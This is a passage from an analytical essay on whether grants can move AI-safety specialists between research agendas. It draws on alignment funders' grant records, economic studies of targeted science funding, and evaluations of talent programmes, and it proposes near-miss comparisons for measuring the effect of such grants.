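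Hubinger also took into account the record of an applicant's collaborator. David Reber had asked for money to build a working demonstration of a theory by Michael Cohen, a safety researcher with a good record. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project but recommended the $3,273 grant, partly because Cohen would be working closely with Reber. If a respected control researcher agreed to work with Hanna, a manager who reasoned like this might fund her before she had any control results of her own.

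Researchers who are free to change direction may not do so. Hubinger was arguing for John Wentworth, whose $35,000 grant in May 2021 was for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that the concepts people use are natural enough for AI systems to learn similar ones without being told to. Wentworth then received $50,000 in December for whatever research he chose. His next grant, in September 2022, was $180,000 for applications of natural abstraction. He had apparently decided to stay with his agenda, which is a good result if the agenda was promising.

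Vanessa Kosoy also stayed with one agenda, but her grant was tied to it more closely. In April 2023, the fund gave her $100,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematics of learning to study what an aligned AI system would be. MIRI paid the other half of her two-year stipend, and the fund had made a similar grant in late 2020. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the central research and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on positive references and on her contributions to other discussions, which suggested that she understood the alignment problem deeply.

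I found no sign that Kosoy wanted to move to another agenda. If she did, those references would help her less, because people who admire her work on learning theory may not know whether she would be good at something else. She might also have to persuade two funders rather than one. It is unclear from the fund's description whether she could spend the money on a different agenda.

Charity law made the most flexible grants harder to give. In December 2021 the fund passed Wentworth's open-ended grant and Hartree's period of study to a private funder. It worried that Wentworth's general research might include work a charity couldn't support. On Hartree's grant, Habryka noted that the public benefit of "independent study" is sometimes hard to prove. He still thought it was good for people at effective altruism organisations to reconsider their careers occasionally, with financial support, because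 few of them earned enough to save for it. A similar argument could be made for funding Hanna.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a note from the fund explaining why paying people to learn new skills could be charitable. The grants would help people become more knowledgeable about catastrophic risks and perhaps change careers "to fully invest in these issues". That justification describes someone entering the field. It could probably cover Hanna too, since she would also become more knowledgeable, but its writer doesn't seem to have had her in mind.

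### Grants from 2022 and 2023

The fund grew quickly after 2021. Its next report lists 327 grants, most with only a one-line description, so they are more useful as examples than for counting.

Many of the recipients cited were new to the field. Brian Porter received $60,000 to spend a year moving from academic philosophy to alignment, and an anonymous mathematician received $5,300 to learn machine learning and reproduce an interpretability paper. Some grants provided bridge funding. One anonymous person received $12,000 for two months' living expenses while waiting to join a think tank, and another received $11,560 for a two-month stipend that included bridge funding to finish a report on AI governance.

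Logan Smith received two grants for work on different subjects. The first, in January 2022, was $40,000 to build tools that would use language models to help alignment researchers. Eight months later he received another $40,000 for "continued work on shard theory". Neither grant description mentions a change of subject, but the word "continued" suggests that he had switched before the fund agreed to pay for the new work. He may not have spent long enough on the first subject to count as a specialist, but the grants show that the fund would pay a researcher to work on a new subject soon after funding him to work on another.

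Two smaller grants funded comparisons of agendas. Jack Ryan received $25,000 to evaluate theoretical alignment agendas, and Sam Marks received $26,000 for three people to spend three weeks reviewing agendas, or about $8,700 per person. A grant like this might suit Hanna before she commits to nine months of control research, since three weeks of comparing agendas could persuade her to choose a third one or stay where she is.

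### Recipients of the other programmes

Coefficient Giving profiles four recipients. Souly came from software engineering and Cai from a biology startup. Robi Rahman was moving out of chemical engineering after three years of working in order to donate part of his income. He used his grant for four months of part-time study and internships. Cecil Abungu had specialised in constitutional law and received a year's support in early 2020 to move into research on AI governance.

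None of the four came from another alignment agenda. Abungu received a second grant, for a doctorate in law and AI at Cambridge, which let him continue in the field the first had helped him enter. According to Coefficient Giving, he expected that without it he would have had to take other work to pay for the degree. Under the earlier categories, four of these five grants funded entry into the field and one funded continued work. The funder chose these examples, so they can't show how it divided its other grants.

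BlueDot Impact doesn't name any recipients on its page about its 84 career transition grants. It does list the recipients of its smaller Rapid Grants who agreed to be public, and it has described the first 77 of those grants. They totaled a little over $50,000, or about $650 each, and most went to course participants and facilitators working on technical safety research. The money mainly paid for computing and access to AI models.

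BlueDot also invited some people to apply for funding for work they were already doing. A funder could do the same with specialists by writing to people who had published in one agenda for several years, asking whether they had doubts about it, and offering to pay for time to try another. Even if most said no, the replies would show how many specialists want to move, which nobody can learn from a list of grants.

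### What the records leave out

The two grants missing from the December 2021 report were probably large. The fund reported distributing about $2.08 million, but the 32 grants described add up to about $1.78 million. If the figures cover the same set of grants, the missing two total roughly $300,000, an average of $150,000 each. If both went to specialists changing agenda, those specialists could have received more than all the continuing alignment researchers combined.

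The public record is much less complete for the later period. Of the 327 recipients, 52 asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. Roughly 70 more grants are listed as "Anonymous", so the public cannot connect more than a third of the grants to a named person. Many of the anonymous entries describe the work, but readers cannot check what the recipient did before, so they cannot tell a newcomer from a specialist.

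The unnamed recipients may not be typical, since their 52 grants averaged about $27,000, compared with about $39,000 for the rest. In the forum discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one commenter suspected that some people, especially early in their careers, didn't want to be publicly associated with effective altruism or existential risk over a fairly small grant. If so, counting only the named grants understates the number of newcomers. But specialists who haven't told their employers they are leaving also have a good reason to ask for privacy.

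Descriptions also became less informative as the fund grew. In the May 2021 report, three of the 13 individual grants are unclear. In the December report, ten of the 23 are, and Bergal and colleagues explain that they had more grants to describe and limited time. Even the longer accounts contain gaps. Turner's 2019 grant begins the longest record of a specialist changing direction, but the fund's own page omits it from the list of Turner's earlier funding. The copy that Bergal and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum includes it.

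The sorted grants are now about five years old, and BlueDot's transition programme didn't exist when the fund made them. The programme's 84 grants would be a much better test of what funders do today, especially if BlueDot published each person's previous and new fields, which it could do without naming anyone.

Even complete records of recipients would leave out the people who were turned down and those who never applied. In the second half of 2021 the fund accepted 54% of the applications that it didn't reject at first glance, but it didn't say how many came from specialists who wanted to change agenda. The zero in the table would be strong evidence about the fund's preferences if it had refused 20 such applications, but no evidence if it had received none.

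## How much funding it takes to change a scientist's direction

None of the 2021 alignment grants clearly paid a specialist to change research agendas, possibly because specialists cost more to move than funders usually pay. Nobody seems to have measured that cost in alignment, but the economist Kyle Myers measured something close to it for American biomedical science in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020).

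Scientists can apply to the NIH for ordinary grants to fund projects of their own, or they can answer requests for applications, which are one-off competitions with money reserved for a subject the agency has chosen. One such call was for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on people. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio and to respond to requests from Congress. Scientists who answer a call despite having worked on something else presumably think the money is worth the change. Myers used their choices to estimate how much money makes up for a given change in research direction.

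### Putting a price on distance

To measure distance, Myers used an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine that estimates how closely two documents are related. It gives each topic in a document a weight:

w = λ × √(1/f)

Here f is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ depends mainly on how often this document uses it. To get the similarity of two documents, the algorithm multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Suppose two abstracts share the topics of mice, which occurs in a quarter of all documents, and Zika virus, which occurs in one in 10,000. If λ is 1 for both topics in both abstracts, mice add 2 × 2 = 4 to the similarity and Zika adds 100 × 100 = 10,000. On this measure, two scientists who both study Zika are therefore much closer than two who both use mice.

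Myers scored each call against the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers. But a scientist's proposed project may be closer to their past work than the call is, or further from it, so Myers used applicants' proposals to predict how far everyone else would have had to move.

Myers then needed variation in funding, which came from the calls' purses. A purse is the total sum available to a call's winners, and some are much larger than others. A larger purse also attracts more competitors, which reduces its value to each applicant. So Myers predicted how many competitors each scientist would expect, based on how well the call suited everyone else, and held that number constant.

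Finally, he estimated how much similarity and the purse each changed the chance that a scientist would apply. Dividing the effect of similarity by the effect of the purse gives the price of distance. The data contained 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the average chance of applying was about 5.5 in 10,000. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* repeats the estimate with different ways of scoring a scientist's earlier papers:

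| How earlier papers count | Effect of purse | Effect of similarity | Similarity ÷ purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest paper from the past five years | 4.1 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Closest paper of all | 4.2 | 23.5 | 5.6 |
| Average of all papers | 4.8 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Median of all papers | 4.7 | 15.1 | 3.2 |

Each effect is the number of extra applications per 10,000 pairings when the purse or the similarity rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. By these figures, a call that is one standard deviation less similar to a scientist's work needs a purse three to six standard deviations larger to be equally attractive. Few purses can be that far above average, so this estimate assumes that money has the same effect at sums the NIH rarely offers.

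The finding that similarity matters more than money does not depend on that assumption. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A scientist at the 80th percentile is closer to the subject than most colleagues but is still very unlikely to apply.

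### The fourfold figure

The 2018 working paper of *The Elasticity of Science* reported that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $333,000 a year. The abstract of the published article gives neither figure. It says that even a small change of direction requires substantial funding "in expectation", meaning after allowing for the chance of not winning. Neither the abstract nor the appendix explains why the figures were left out, but Myers doesn't seem to have abandoned them, because the appendix still gives the fourfold increase as his main result.

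One standard deviation is a fairly small change in topic. The appendix describes a scientist who has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial, and an average one would be a trial of a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), both also in rhesus monkeys. The scientist would want about four times the funding to choose the SIV project over the dengue one. Hanna's move from interpretability to control, with nine months of relearning, looks like a bigger change.

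The NIH pays far less extra than this. Over the life of a grant, awards from its calls for applications were about 8% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year, and about 12% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. A premium that small can't have paid for many moves to distant topics, so the agency probably fills its calls mostly with people who were already working on something close.

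*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), which analyses biomedical publications, suggests that researchers who leave familiar areas to follow targeted funding may do less influential work, as the pivot penalty would predict. It endorses Gläser's earlier conclusion that the most effective way to promote a subject is to fund the people already working on it. A funder who followed this advice would give Hanna's money to an existing control researcher. But a new agenda has few existing researchers, and most of them may already have all the money they can use.

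### What the winners did next

Targeted awards increased the number of papers that scientists published by 16 to 24%, according to Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of the working paper. The papers don't seem to have been better than those from ordinary grants. In the version of the published analysis that considered the most control variables, both kinds of award raised the average impact factor of the journals a winner published in by about 7%. (A journal's impact factor reflects how often other papers cite its articles.)

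Myers became more favorable to targeted funding between the two versions. In 2018 he found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research quite similar. By 2020 he thought calls might more than make up for their extra cost by attracting more productive scientists. Before applying, people who answered calls and people who sought ordinary grants had published about the same number of papers as first or last author. Afterwards, those who answered calls published about 14% more. These are simple averages that include unsuccessful applicants, but they fit his explanation. If he is right, calls are useful partly because they attract better applicants, whether or not the money changes what any of them does.

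The change of subject mostly didn't last. Dinerstein reports that many winners went back to their primary interests once the award ended, and quotes Myers as saying that meaningful long-run changes would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) covers 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. It compares scientists who won thematic grants, whose aims the funder proposes, with scientists who won grants for aims of their own. Those with thematic grants made larger changes of subject, but both groups tended to move back toward their earlier subjects when the funding ended.

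The drift among people who had set their own aims matters more for Hanna, since nobody would be telling her to study control. A researcher can freely choose a new subject and still return to the old one. However, these scientists had project grants, and many probably kept their old research going, so returning to it would have been easier for them than for someone who had resigned.

Other studies disagree about whether targeted funding changes researchers' direction at all. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compared researchers' publications before, during and after grants in Norway and Switzerland. It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt shifts than open ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive subject, but the rest of the same researchers' work changed only gradually. A funder that looked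 only at the papers it had paid for would therefore have overestimated its influence.

An early account of the project by Brady, Traag and colleagues, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, reported that targeted funding aligned closely with what researchers published. The two findings are compatible if the grants went to people who were already working on the targeted subject.

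*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) followed funded and rejected applicants to targeted calls in Sweden. Applicants moved towards the subject of the call more than comparable scientists who hadn't applied, but funded applicants moved no faster than rejected ones. Perhaps writing the proposal gave people ideas they pursued with or without the grant, or they applied because they had already decided to move. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully separated the effect of the money from differences between the people who got it and those who didn't.

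The most encouraging result for funders comes from American clean energy research. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* that funded scientists moved towards the subject of their grant more than matched scientists did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a government programme that explicitly tries to attract researchers new to clean energy, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

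The choice of comparison group may explain some of the difference between the Swedish and American results. A rejected applicant has shown an interest in the new subject, while a matched scientist may never have considered it. Part of the movement that Popp and colleagues measured could therefore reflect interest that predated the grant. Still, the contrast between ARPA-E and the general calls suggests that it helps when funders say plainly that they want people from other fields. The alignment programmes could likewise state that they want specialists from other agendas.

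### What professors say they would do with a grant

All these studies infer people's reasons from what they applied for or published. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked researchers directly. They surveyed professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding and asked each to imagine suddenly receiving a grant to spend on any research project. The size and length of the grant varied at random, up to $2 million and ten years. The professors chose from five ways the grant would change their work: riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to their current ones, larger versions of ongoing projects, or more accurate and reliable results.

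Professors offered larger grants were more likely to expand their existing work, while those offered smaller grants were more likely to try something less related. This suggests that modest sums can encourage exploration, perhaps because a small grant can cover a first attempt at a new subject but not a major expansion of an old one.

Making a grant 15 to 30% larger or longer changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more for who applies than for what recipients do with the money.

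Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. For those without it, a few more years of funding apparently didn't make up for an insecure job. Hanna has no tenure either, so the promise of a job after her grant might make her more willing to take risks than extending the grant from nine months to 12 would.

The survey also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. Myers and Tham assumed that a grant of A dollars lasting D years is worth an amount proportional to

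A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

and estimated that γ is about 0.8. A 1% increase in money is then worth about as much as a 4% increase in time. For a grant of $300,000 over three years, the median at these universities, an extra $3,000 would be worth about six extra weeks. On average, professors would give up around $50,000 to make a grant a year longer.

Hanna would probably trade off money and time differently from most professors, who have a university salary whether their grant lasts three years or four. If she stretched $63,000 from nine months to a year, her monthly income would fall from $7,000 to $5,250.

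The professors were also answering questions about hypothetical grants. Myers and Tham found that the salaries they reported closely matched public records, which suggests that respondents answered carefully and honestly but doesn't show that they can predict their own behavior.

Real grants may have larger effects when they differ in more than size and length. Myers and Tham describe earlier research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives leading biomedical scientists larger and longer grants than the NIH does, with fewer restrictions. Its scientists were more likely to change direction and produced more high-impact and more low-impact papers. It is hard to say which feature of the grants was responsible, or how far the results would apply to less eminent people.

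### From laboratories to individuals

An extra $1 million a year is about 16 times BlueDot's average transition grant and five times its largest, but it pays for a whole lab. In the earlier study of funding gaps, labs that relied on a single main grant had about seven people. If $1 million a year supports seven people, it comes to about $107,000 per person for nine months, which is within BlueDot's range.

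Comparing the dollar amounts of NIH awards and transition grants can mislead, because a dollar of each is worth a different amount to the scientist deciding whether to move. Most of an NIH award pays for staff, equipment and materials, and the head of the lab can't take it home, while a transition grant is mainly income. A scientist who wants an extra $1 million in research funds before changing subject might do it for a far smaller increase in salary, so the NIH figure could greatly exaggerate what it would take to move an individual.

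Equipment makes biomedical research more expensive to redirect. A single piece often costs over $100,000, Myers notes, whereas an alignment researcher can usually switch subjects with the same computers. But equipment probably doesn't account for most of the extra $4 million over a four-year grant. That would buy as many as 40 such machines, and a lab that moves from one monkey virus to another would need far fewer. The rest presumably reflects the time it takes to learn, the work a lab gives up, and scientists' preference for their own subject. Hanna faces the first two but doesn't have that preference.

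Scientists' lack of interest in the new subject may account for a large part of the price. The NIH uses calls to support neglected subjects, and scientists may have neglected some of them because they find them dull or unpromising. Myers's estimate covers everyone who could have applied, including the many who had no wish to move. In the earlier decision rule, V is what the new work is worth to the person, and it was probably close to zero for most of these scientists. Hanna has already decided that control is more useful than interpretability, so her V is high and the grant might only have to cover her rent.

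Some alignment researchers who care about the mission will still be expensive to redirect. Someone who believes interpretability is the best hope of preventing a disaster might refuse to leave it for any sum, while a colleague who has stopped believing in it might switch if a grant covered living costs. The funding required therefore probably varies more in alignment than in biomedical science, which makes an average less useful.

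Hanna's move is harder than the typical NIH one because she has no lab to divide between old and new research. The head of a lab can put two people on the new subject and leave the other five where they are. If the project fails, the lab still has its old research, with the staff and reputation to continue it. BlueDot would require Hanna to spend all her time on the transition.

This may also make Hanna more likely to keep working on control after she switches, since she would have no old project to return to. But if interpretability teams are hiring when her grant ends and control teams are not, she will probably go back, as many of the NIH and British scientists did. A funder who wants her to stay should think about who will pay her in the tenth month.

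## Whether recipients would have moved anyway

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programmes in 2026. She used AI to search for each programme's claims about its results, then checked every figure against the live page. None of the programmes had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who hadn't taken part. Those that discussed what participants would have done otherwise had only asked the participants themselves.

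Only two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but did not say which roles count as impactful or how many graduates the figure covers. Funders may know more than they publish. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said in response to the audit that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

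Most of the 17 are training programmes with mentors, coursework or a group of peers, so even good data about them would be a poor guide to what happens when a funder sends Hanna money and leaves her to study on her own. Data on cash grants are scarcer still. A reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund how many of the people it had paid to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later, and the fund had nothing public to share. Its informal checks suggested that the grants often helped people move faster, and it was planning more thorough evaluations.

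### What the follow-ups found

In 2021, Nuño Sempere, an outsider to the fund, rated 23 of its early grants from two rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for signs of what each recipient had produced.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
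| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 did at least as well as expected, but more than a third of the money went to people he could find very little about. He was at first inclined to count these grants as failures, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

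Sempere rated grants of all kinds, so his ratings aren't a success rate for career changes. One grant paid Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. Views per video rose from about 20,000 to an average of 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected. But Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and he might have made many of the same videos without the grant.

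Sempere also noticed that recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better than the rest. He suggested that people may pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and later get paid for it. A funder can raise its success rate by choosing such people, but they are also the most likely to continue without its money. BlueDot's preference for applicants who are already moving has the same drawback. If Hanna spends her evenings reproducing control experiments, a grant to her is more likely to succeed, but she is also more likely to eventually move into control research without one.

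In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, which Asya Bergal describes, 60% of the 329 respondents listed a programme or organisation that her team was funding among the top four influences on their careers. University groups came up most often, at 25%. Fourteen people named Open Philanthropy itself, perhaps because of a grant, although its staff and research also influence people.

The respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the survey can't show who didn't enter the field. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, ten of the recipients enter the field, and all ten call the grant decisive. A survey of people in the field could reach those ten but would miss the other 90. An influence may also have changed less than it seems. Bergal quotes a grant recipient who would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway.

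In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. More than a third of the respondents working on alignment were doing independent research, which often depends on grants. Part of the programme's success may therefore be due to another funder's decision to keep funding its alumni.

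In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters argues that anyone keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid would probably have found another way into alignment. That is plausible, but MATS didn't ask participants about it. The other 70% may not have needed the full amount. MATS later cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni.

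People answering such a question afterwards also know how the programme turned out, unlike someone deciding whether to give up a salary, so the survey may understate how much money mattered at the time. A transition grant is mostly money, whereas MATS also offers peers and mentorship. Among MATS alumni, 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% rated mentorship that highly.

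The survey's figures on publications are harder to use. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Someone who answers "possibly" may think they would quite likely have published anyway, so the combined figure does not estimate what MATS added.

AI Safety Camp, which puts participants into small teams for short research projects, commissioned an assessment from Arb Research and published it in full. Arb tracked 101 participants and found 21 who published on AI or AI safety for the first time afterwards, not counting their camp projects. As a rough allowance for what would have happened without the camp, it then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, who might have published anyway. That left eight of the 21.

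Arb estimated that the camp spent about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. It calculated that a year of retraining on a Long-Term Future Fund grant cost $53,000 on average, so the camp looked cheaper even if every grant had produced a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Both of Arb's directors are camp alumni, although the person who did the assessment worked independently.

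### A trial with a control group

A trial from outside AI safety shows how misleading a placement rate can be. *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) studies two Polish programmes that help women get technology jobs. Both had more applicants than places, so places could be allocated at random. In the mentoring programme, each mentor chose two candidates instead of the usual one, and one of the two was picked at random for the place.

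Four months after the programme ended, 42% of the mentored women had a technology job, compared with 29% of the women whom mentors had chosen but who missed out in the draw. The programme therefore added 13 percentage points, and about seven in ten of the graduates who had technology jobs would have found one anyway. If the programme had reported only on its graduates, it would have claimed the full 42%. The gap was no smaller after 12 months, so the programme did more than speed up moves that the women would soon have made without it.

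Mentors tended to choose women who were likely to succeed without them. Applicants similar to those the mentors chose gained only about half as much as the applicants who stood to gain most. In the latest version of their paper, Athey and Palikot (2026) report that an algorithm that chose applicants by predicted benefit outperformed the mentors' selections by 11%.

These women had already learned some IT skills and wanted a first job in the industry, and the programmes gave them mentoring or practical assignments rather than money. They resemble newcomers to alignment more than they resemble Hanna. But the selection problem probably still applies, because a funder that asks for an impressive record will tend to select people who have other options.

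Coefficient Giving's rule that candidates must lack adequate funding elsewhere only partly screens out people who would have moved anyway. It excludes those whom another funder would pay, but not those who would have used their savings to make the move.

A similar problem may affect who applies. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that a grant can fund a mid-career professional's transition but "something else has to spark it". If so, most applicants have already decided to move, and the people whose plans a funder could change the most may never apply.

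### Speed and exceptional recipients

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It deliberately chooses the strongest applicants, even though some would have entered the field anyway. In the alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Bryce Cai similarly estimated that his cash grant saved him several months.

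Thomas-Walters accepted that speed matters, but pointed out that a programme can measure it the same way as entry. MATS could compare how long accepted and rejected applicants take to get their first safety job.

A few exceptional people may also matter more than all the others. According to a retrospective on MATS's summer 2023 programme, the top one to five scholars plausibly account for most of the impact. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, says the organisation would not exist without MATS. If he is right, MATS's role in creating Apollo could easily outweigh dozens of ordinary placements.

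Suppose one of BlueDot's 84 recipients does as much good as the other 83 combined, and half of those 83 moved only because of their grants. If the exceptional recipient also needed the grant, the programme caused about three-quarters of the total good. If not, it caused about a quarter. The share depends mostly on whether that one person needed the grant, and Thomas-Walters expects the most impressive applicants to be the most likely to enter the field without one.

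Hobbhahn's case doesn't clearly support either side of this argument. He was already doing safety research when he joined MATS, so he would probably have stayed in the field without it. But by his account, the programme changed what he did within the field. A study that counted only people entering alignment would not have measured this effect.

### The cost of each additional mover

A funder can turn any assumption about additionality into a price:

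cost per additional mover = mean grant ÷ share of recipients who moved because of the grant

With BlueDot's mean grant of about $63,000, three assumed shares give very different prices.

| Assumed share | Additional movers from 84 grants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 | $630,000 |
| 25% | 21 | $252,000 |
| 50% | 42 | $126,000 |

If grants change the plans of 50% of recipients, the cost per additional researcher looks reasonable for someone who goes on to do several years of good work. If they change the plans of only 10%, the same money would pay an existing researcher $200,000 a year for three years. The 13-percentage-point effect in the Polish mentoring trial would imply a cost of about $485,000, but nine months' income could easily change more people's plans than a volunteer mentor does.

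This formula leaves out the benefit of recipients moving sooner. Suppose 21 of the 84 recipients moved only because of their grants, and each did two years of work that they wouldn't otherwise have done. Another 42 moved four months sooner because of their grants, and the grants made no difference to the other 21. The programme would have produced 56 extra years of work at about $95,000 each. The formula would count only 42 of those years, at about $126,000 each.

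In a related area of funding, Coefficient Giving awarded about $13 million in 2026 to 28 organisations working on effective giving and careers. It estimated their average social return at roughly 5,500 times the money, but called its estimates early and uncertain. It also found that applicants tracked their outcomes in very different ways, and was considering shared standards. Any such estimate depends on how many people would have changed their plans anyway. If a careers programme changes half as many people's plans as its funder assumed, its estimated return should also fall by about half.

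### How a near-miss comparison would work

In a near-miss comparison, an evaluator compares applicants just above a funding cutoff with applicants just below it. The two groups should be similar except that one got the money. Thomas-Walters recommends this design because talent programmes already score their applicants and reject most of them. For a transition grant, it would go like this:

1. Reviewers score every application, and the funder records the scores and the cutoff.
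2. An evaluator decides which outcome to measure and when, and publishes the plan before seeing any results.
3. Eighteen months after the funding decisions, someone who doesn't know who got a grant finds out what the applicants on both sides are doing.
4. The evaluator compares the two groups close to the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff for a grant is 70 out of 100. Sixty percent of applicants who scored 70 to 74 have moved, compared with 45% of those who scored 65 to 69. The grants didn't necessarily cause the whole 15-percentage-point gap, because applicants with higher scores may be more likely to move even without a grant. A regression discontinuity design deals with this by fitting a trend on each side of the cutoff and measuring the gap between the two trends at the cutoff. If the trend below the cutoff reaches 50% at a score of 70 and the trend above it starts at 58%, the estimated effect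 is eight percentage points.

The design works best when small differences in score mean little, which is probably the case here. In one set of assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the average rating barely changed over time, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more out of ten. One of the two strongest performers had started below average.

Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. If BlueDot turned Hanna down and Coefficient Giving funded her, she would count as someone who moved without BlueDot's grant. Counting her that way is correct if BlueDot wants to know what its own money adds, but it would understate what transition grants achieve in general.

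The evaluator could find many of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in publications, without surveying anyone. A programme would still need past applicants' permission or another legal basis to use their scores this way, since it collected the scores for a different purpose.

The small number of grants is a bigger obstacle. A simple comparison needs about 210 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the one in the Polish mentoring trial, at the 5% significance level. BlueDot has made 84 transition grants, and many recipients presumably scored well above the cutoff. If 30 were close to it, a comparison with 30 rejected applicants would reliably detect only an effect of about 36 percentage points or more. Even with all 84 recipients and as many rejected applicants, the effect would have to be at least about 22 points. A regression discontinuity design usually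 needs more people than a simple comparison.

BlueDot could run the study and find no statistically significant effect even if its grants worked fairly well. It would still learn that a very large effect is unlikely, but it couldn't conclude that the grants had failed.

The Long-Term Future Fund had a larger pool of rejected applications. The acceptance rates that Bergal and colleagues give for January 2022 to April 2023 imply about 550 rejections, about 330 of them after more than a first look. Many of the rejected applications were for research or events rather than career changes. BlueDot's Rapid Grants are numerous enough, but most are probably too small to change a career by themselves.

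Several funders could pool their data instead. Reviewers at different programmes use scores differently, so the evaluator would compare applicants within each programme first and then combine the results. The study might then show that transition grants work, but not which funder's grants work best. It would mainly measure the effect on borderline applicants. That would help BlueDot decide whether to make 100 grants instead of 84, but it would reveal less about the effect on its strongest recipients.

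A lottery would be simpler to interpret. If BlueDot had money for 20 more grants and 40 borderline applicants it couldn't rank with any confidence, it could draw lots, as the Polish mentoring programme did. Kidd opposes randomising places at MATS because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. He also thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, so a slightly worse cohort could be a serious loss. His point about mentors hardly applies to cash grants, and drawing lots would do little to weaken a cohort when reviewers can't tell the applicants apart.

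### Detecting a change of agenda

Thomas-Walters proposes to measure whether someone is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. That makes sense for a software engineer who wants to enter the field, but Hanna already meets this standard before she applies. She would still meet it 18 months later whether she had moved to control or stayed in interpretability, so her grant would appear to have done nothing. The measure would detect a change only if she left the field.

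Existing follow-ups have the same problem. MATS asked alumni whether they were "working/interning on AI alignment/control", which covers both Hanna's old agenda and her new one. Arb Research assumed that established researchers gained nothing after the camp, and it counted people as new researchers only if they had not published on AI before. These choices were reasonable for studying entry into the field, but they meant that a specialist who changed agenda could not count as a success.

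A better measure for specialists would be which agenda they are working on 18 months after the funding decision. The funder would record each applicant's current agenda and the one they hoped to join. At 18 months, two people who didn't know who had received grants would independently judge which agenda took up most of each applicant's work. They would base this on the applicant's recent papers, code and project descriptions, with any acknowledgements of funding removed.

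They would need to agree in advance on how finely to divide the field, so that a move like Hanna's counts as a change of agenda but one that takes a few weeks of learning doesn't.

Checking at eighteen months also gives her time to use what she has learned. Her grant would have ended nine months earlier, so it would be clear whether she was doing control research. Papers take time to appear, so the assessors should look at her current projects as well. A second check after three years would show whether she had gone back to her earlier work, as many scientists in the studies of targeted funding did.

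Suppose several funders together find 20 specialists just above their funding cutoffs and 20 just below. Eighteen months later, 19 people in each group work in AI safety, so the usual measure, employment in the field, shows no effect. But 12 of the funded specialists have changed agenda, compared with five of the unfunded ones. The grants appear to have caused seven extra moves, or 35% of the funded group. If the average grant was $63,000, each extra move cost $180,000. With groups this small, some of the difference could be luck. Finding even 40 such applicants might be difficult, because specialists changing agenda rarely appear in the public grant records.

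A grant can be useful even if the recipient stays with their old agenda. Hanna might spend three months on control, discover that her old agenda was more promising than she had thought, and return to it with better judgement. The assessors should therefore record why people stayed, and the funder should ask researchers from both agendas to judge the quality of the work.

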